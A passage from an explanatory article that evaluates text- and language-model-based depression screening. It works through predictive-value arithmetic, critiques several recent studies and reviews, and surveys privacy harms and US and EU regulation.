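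Everyone would also fill in a plain symptom questionnaire, preferably twice, so that correcting errors in the first one isn't mistaken for a benefit of language. The comparison model should combine those answers with age and past illness, and it can be simple. *Multimodal prediction of future depressive symptoms in adolescents* used questionnaires, phone reports, interviews, and behavioural and neural measures from 103 teenagers, and an ordinary linear regression was the best model for one of the two depression scales three months later. The study should report how much adding language to the questionnaire answers improves the forecast, measured on people whose data weren't used to build either model.

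Apps that act on their own forecasts, like the one planned at Columbia, complicate this test. If an app predicts a low mood and intervenes to prevent it, a successful intervention will make the prediction look wrong. To learn whether the forecasts are right and whether acting on them helps, the developers would have to withhold the intervention at random on some of the days when the app predicts trouble, and compare the results.

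## What happens when a marker is used to screen or diagnose?

If a phone app wrongly predicts a low mood tomorrow, its user just gets an unneeded cheerful message. Mistakes do more harm when a clinic, employer or school sorts people into ill and well. When an illness is uncommon, most of the people a test flags are well, even if the test is fairly accurate.

A language score with a sensitivity and specificity of .75 flags 290 of every 1,000 people when 8 per cent are depressed. Only 60 of the 290 are ill, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 21 per cent. For sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence $\pi$, the PPV is

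$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{\mathrm{Se}\,\pi}{\mathrm{Se}\,\pi+(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\pi)}$$

If only 10 of the 1,000 people have the condition, the score flags 7 or 8 of them along with about 248 others, and the PPV falls to 3 per cent. A PPV measured in a psychiatric clinic, where half the patients may be depressed, therefore does not predict the PPV in a school.

A figure of .75 is about right for the better language scores. Scores from Gu and colleagues' paragraphs correlated with the PHQ-9 at .66. If both scores follow bell curves, flagging the quarter of people with the highest text scores would catch about 76 per cent of those in the top 8 per cent on the PHQ-9 and leave 79 per cent of everyone else unflagged. With the correlation of .39 reported for Facebook posts, the same rule would catch only about half of that top 8 per cent, and five out of six flagged people would be false alarms.

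### What a language score adds to nine free questions

*Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled sensitivity of .85 for the PHQ-9 (margin of error .79 to .89) and a pooled specificity of .85 (margin of error .82 to .87). The table shows the share of flagged people who are ill at three levels of prevalence.

| Test | 1% ill | 8% ill | 30% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language score (.75 and .75) | 3% | 21% | 56% |
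| PHQ-9 (.85 and .85) | 5% | 33% | 71% |
| Positive on both, if their errors are unrelated | 15% | 60% | 88% |

The last row is the best case for using both tests. Even then, requiring two positive results catches 64 per cent of people who are ill, compared with 85 per cent for the PHQ-9 alone. The two tests' errors are also probably related. The mother of a newborn may tick the boxes for tiredness and poor sleep and then write a paragraph about exhaustion, so both tests could wrongly flag her. A model fitted to PHQ-9 scores also learns to reproduce the questionnaire's mistakes.

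The accuracy of the PHQ-9 varies from place to place. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* (2026) covers 27 validations of the questionnaire in 12 countries of sub-Saharan Africa. Sensitivity ranged from .27 to .95 and specificity from .59 to .99, partly because the cutoffs ranged from 4 to 15. A language score could be more accurate than the PHQ-9 in a particular place, but researchers would have to test both there to find out.

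Supporters of language scores have several replies. One is that nobody has to fill in a form. This matters most where a conversation is already on record. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association raised the possibility that "AI scribes", which write up consultations for doctors, may evolve towards diagnostic roles, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). (The FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration, regulates medical devices.)

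Another reply is that a great deal of text already exists, but text that people wrote for other purposes gives much weaker scores.

Repeated measurement is a better argument for these markers, since few people would fill in the PHQ-9 every day. But each reading brings a new chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, a specificity of .75 gives a well person a 68 per cent chance of at least one flag in four weekly readings. Acting only on two flags in a row would raise the PPV at 8 per cent prevalence from 21 to 44 per cent, but would catch only 56 per cent of people who are ill. If the errors come from a person's usual way of writing, the same well people get flagged every week, and requiring two flags doesn't screen them out.

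The last reply is that people distort their answers on forms, but they can also distort what they write. A pilot who fears losing a licence can answer "not at all" to all nine questions, and can also write a cheerful paragraph. In Onysk and Huys's experiment, text scores improved when people were asked to describe their mood in a positive light. Text is harder to distort only when the writer doesn't know it will be scored, and in that case the writer hasn't agreed to the test.

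### From a score to a diagnosis

A high score is a reason to ask more questions. For a major depressive episode, the DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms in the same two-week period, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must cause significant distress or impairment, and drugs, alcohol or another medical condition must not be the cause. A clinician also has to rule out past mania.

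A text often doesn't show how long symptoms have lasted or what is causing them. Someone who writes "I can't get out of bed and nothing matters" may have felt that way for three days or three months, and may have an underactive thyroid. When the FDA's advisers discussed a chatbot that treats depression, they said a clinician should look for causes such as substance use and metabolic conditions before prescribing it (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025).

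A usable score must also be calibrated, meaning that if an app tells 100 people they each have a 60 per cent chance of being depressed, about 60 of them should be. Many models are poorly calibrated because researchers train them on equal numbers of patients and healthy people. In such a sample, a 60 per cent probability means odds of 1.5 to 1. If 8 per cent of the people screened are depressed, those odds have to be multiplied by .08/.92, which gives .13 to 1, or a probability of about 12 per cent.

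That correction assumes that ill and well people write the same way in the new setting as in the training data. To check, researchers have to give diagnostic interviews to a local sample and compare the stated and actual figures separately for each group the clinic serves. The sample must include people the model did not flag, because interviewing only flagged people gives the PPV but not the number of missed cases. Screening needs particular care at the healthy end of the scale, because most people screened are well and prompted models such as the one Onysk and Huys used can overestimate their symptoms.

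### 553 interviews with reference diagnoses

Few studies test language models against diagnoses from clinical interviews. *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) tested models this way, using 553 American adults who had taken part in research on stressful life events. Trained interviewers asked everyone the same five questions in the same order, about the previous day, a recent difficulty, how they had coped, another unpleasant event and a good one, so that a model could not identify patients by the interviewer's follow-up questions. About 80 people had major depression according to the SCID, a standard diagnostic interview.

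The abstract reports over 80 per cent accuracy across the diagnoses and, for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), "up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall" (recall is also called sensitivity). The two PTSD figures come from different models. An embedding-based classifier reached 89 per cent accuracy but found only 29 per cent of the PTSD cases, while a prompted model reached 98 per cent recall but classified only 25 per cent of people correctly.

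The results for depression show the same split. Zhu and colleagues report sensitivity, accuracy and F1, which are enough to work out the other two columns. The last row applies the pooled PHQ-9 figures to a group in which 14 per cent are depressed.

| Method | Depressed people flagged | Others wrongly flagged | Flagged people who are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting LLaMA-3 8B | 95% | 97% | 14% |
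| Prompting GPT-4.1 Mini | 28% | 4% | 58% |
| RoBERTa embeddings with logistic regression | 43% | 29% | 19% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on these interviews | 79% | 38% | 25% |
| PHQ-9, expected | 85% | 15% | 48% |

LLaMA flagged about 535 of the 553 people, so its high sensitivity means almost nothing. Picking people at random would have been right just as often. The prompt's wording may be part of the reason, because the version printed in the paper has the model look for signs of "a psychiatric disorder" in general, and most people can describe some distress when an interviewer asks about a recent difficulty.

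The six embedding classifiers tested had the opposite problem. They missed most of the depressed people, finding between 7 and 43 per cent of them. Their accuracy was as high as 84 per cent, but labelling everyone as not depressed would have been right 86 per cent of the time, because only 14 of the roughly 100 people in the test group were depressed.

Zhu and colleagues argue that high sensitivity matters more than avoiding false alarms in an early-warning tool, because a flag could prompt someone to see a doctor. That is reasonable if the flags carry some information. The fine-tuned model's flags do, but its sensitivity of 79 per cent is based on only 14 people, 11 of whom it flagged, and is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 49 to 95 per cent. The abstract also says that such models can improve substantially on questionnaires, but the study never tested a questionnaire.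 The PHQ-9 row in the table is based on different people, so it is only a rough guide, and it does not support that claim.

### Chatbots as screeners

The results look better in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies. It reports that large language models reached sensitivities of .84 to .93 and specificities of .80 to .96 for depression and anxiety. The upper ends of both ranges are well above the PHQ-9's .85.

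But only one of the five studies in the review's chart of sensitivities is about depression. Two are about cognitive impairment, one is about schizophrenia and one is about PTSD after childbirth. The depression study used app diaries from 91 people and set its threshold for depression at a PHQ-9 score of 10, so it can't show an advantage over the PHQ-9.

"Chatbot" is also a loose label here. Some of the 18 studies evaluated programs that only present a questionnaire in a chat window, such as Tess, which gave the PHQ-9 to 3,895 people over 65. Others involved no conversation.

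Researchers tried to identify women with high scores on a PTSD questionnaire from 1,295 accounts of giving birth, and the results depended heavily on the method. Prompting ChatGPT gave a sensitivity of .20 and a specificity of .99, while a classifier fitted to embeddings gave .85 and .75. If 5 per cent of 1,000 mothers have PTSD, prompting would find 10 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 10 others. The embedding classifier would find about 43 and wrongly flag about 238. A hospital with one part-time psychologist might prefer prompting, while one that can interview hundreds of women might prefer the classifier.

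In 1,064 people who had completed unfinished sentences, a classifier using embeddings detected depression better than prompting a language model without examples did (AUC .84 against .72), but the two methods were practically equal for suicide risk (.72 and .73).

Morales Gil and colleagues judged most of the evidence to have a moderate risk of bias. Most studies measured people only once, so they can't show whether a tool stays accurate over time. The reviewers still call the performance clinically relevant, which seems generous because few of the figures are about screening ordinary patients.

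### 201 papers and no patient outcomes

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviews 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used a language model, usually one related to BERT, to detect mental illness in text. None described a rigorous clinical validation, such as a randomised trial, and as far as the reviewers know, none of the systems is in routine care.

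Most papers looked for depression (74 per cent), studied English text (76 per cent) and used social media posts (66 per cent). In 68 per cent, the researchers defined illness by their own method, such as keywords or the forum where a post appeared, or didn't say how they defined it. Only 17 papers reported that trained clinicians supplied the labels. Some equated depression with negative mood or with suicide risk.

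Readers often cannot tell whom the models were tested on. Only 21 per cent of papers report any demographic information, and 11 papers report race, ethnicity or cultural background. Five discuss whether a model is equally fair to different groups. Papers with at least one medically affiliated author generally used better data, but they made up only 38 per cent of the total.

The papers also disagree about how ready the systems are. One paper warns against using its models in practice to label people's mental states. The childbirth study says its system "has the potential to fit seamlessly into routine obstetric care", although at a specificity of .75 it would flag a quarter of the mothers without PTSD.

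Neither review describes a trial in which acting on a language score improved patients' health. Their searches ended in January and May 2025, so they would have missed any later trial. The closest study in Morales Gil and colleagues' review followed 34 patients and health workers who used a chatbot called Vickybot. After two weeks, their anxiety and depression had not changed significantly, though burnout had fallen moderately. The study had no comparison group, and the chatbot did more than screen.

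To find out whether screening helps, a trial would have to randomly assign which clinicians see the score, then compare the symptoms of all patients in both groups months later. Even a very accurate score won't help patients if the clinic has no appointments to offer.

### Harms from wrong scores and from correct ones

False alarms use up clinicians' time. If each flagged person needs a half-hour interview, clinicians using the language score in the opening example would spend 145 hours to find 60 depressed people, or about 2.4 hours each. With the PHQ-9, they would spend about 1.5 hours for each of the 68 it finds. A false alarm can also affect a person's later care. If "possible depression" stays in a woman's medical record, a doctor may attribute her tiredness to low mood and miss her anaemia.

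A marker can miss a much larger share of cases in one group than in others without lowering its overall sensitivity much. Suppose a score has a sensitivity of .80 for 80 per cent of a clinic's depressed patients and .40 for the other 20 per cent. Its overall sensitivity is .72, which looks acceptable, but the smaller group makes up 43 per cent of the missed cases. Something similar could happen to Black patients if clinics relied on Facebook text, where depression markers worked far less well for Black users. Morales Gil and colleagues cite similar evidence from tools that track behaviour through sensors, which ranked depressed people from some groups as lower risk than healthier people from others.

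Correct scores can also do harm, because a score computed from staff emails or pupils' essays can reveal an illness that the writer has chosen to keep private. If an employer scored the messages of 10,000 people with the classifier from the opening example, it would wrongly mark 2,300 as depressed and correctly mark 600, and those 600 might be harmed more. An insurer could use such a score to set a premium, and a platform could use it to choose which advertisements to show.

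Bleuze and colleagues point out that social media users seldom get the chance to consent to the collection of their posts for this research. Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health*, reviewed 35 studies and found that only six addressed legal compliance and seven checked for bias. They also relay a warning that silent monitoring of social media could exploit vulnerable people, particularly adolescents.

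### American law

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. The FDA distinguishes between software that isn't a device, low-risk products on which it chooses not to enforce its rules, and devices that it must review before sale. The category depends largely on what the maker claims, so an app that invites users to reflect on their mood may not need review, while one that runs the same model and claims to detect depression would.

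On 6 November 2025 the FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI for mental health. The agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental-health condition. It had authorised aids for assessing ADHD and diagnosing autism, but these don't use generative AI. Jay Gupta of the FDA listed inaccurate outputs, misinterpretation, delayed detection of a crisis and wrong treatment decisions among the risks of diagnostic software. Gupta said the agency's assessment of a tool depends on its diagnostic role, its data and its intended users.

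The company Kintsugi screens for depression and anxiety from the sound of people's voices. At the same meeting, its head, Grace Chang, said it was about to apply through the De Novo pathway, the FDA's route for new kinds of device. She also said the company validates its tool against structured clinical interviews, a more demanding test than agreement with a questionnaire.

The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. They were more comfortable with it treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe ones. They suggested that trials may need to show that such a device does as well as one with human involvement, and that it would help if the device could confirm that the user has a diagnosed depressive disorder. They also wanted the statistics to account for false negatives, which studies that report only accuracy can hide.

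The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA. In August 2026, the agency asked in a discussion paper how it should assess generative-AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper creates no new duties. By early November, patients, providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

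American privacy law leaves a larger gap. HIPAA, the main health-privacy law, covers healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors. It generally doesn't apply to a social media company that infers depression from its users' posts, or to an employer that infers it from staff messages.

### European law

How the European Union's Medical Device Regulation applies to software also depends on the maker's stated purpose. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, as with a tool that assesses suicide risk.

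Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical and safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as faces, voices and ways of moving. Under European Commission guidelines published the same month, the ban doesn't cover a tool that judges an article's tone from its text, because text isn't biometric data, but it does cover inferring emotions from the way somebody types.

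The guidelines also say that the medical exception doesn't cover systems meant to detect burnout or depression at work. An employer would therefore break the ban by looking for depression in the sound of its staff's voices, but apparently not by looking for it in the wording of their emails. The guidelines' example is an article, not an employee's email, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

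That employer would still have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives health data special protection. The Court of Justice has ruled that this protection extends to sensitive facts that someone could infer from other data, so it very probably covers a depression score computed from emails. The employer would need explicit consent or one of a few other legal grounds, and European data-protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer's request for consent.
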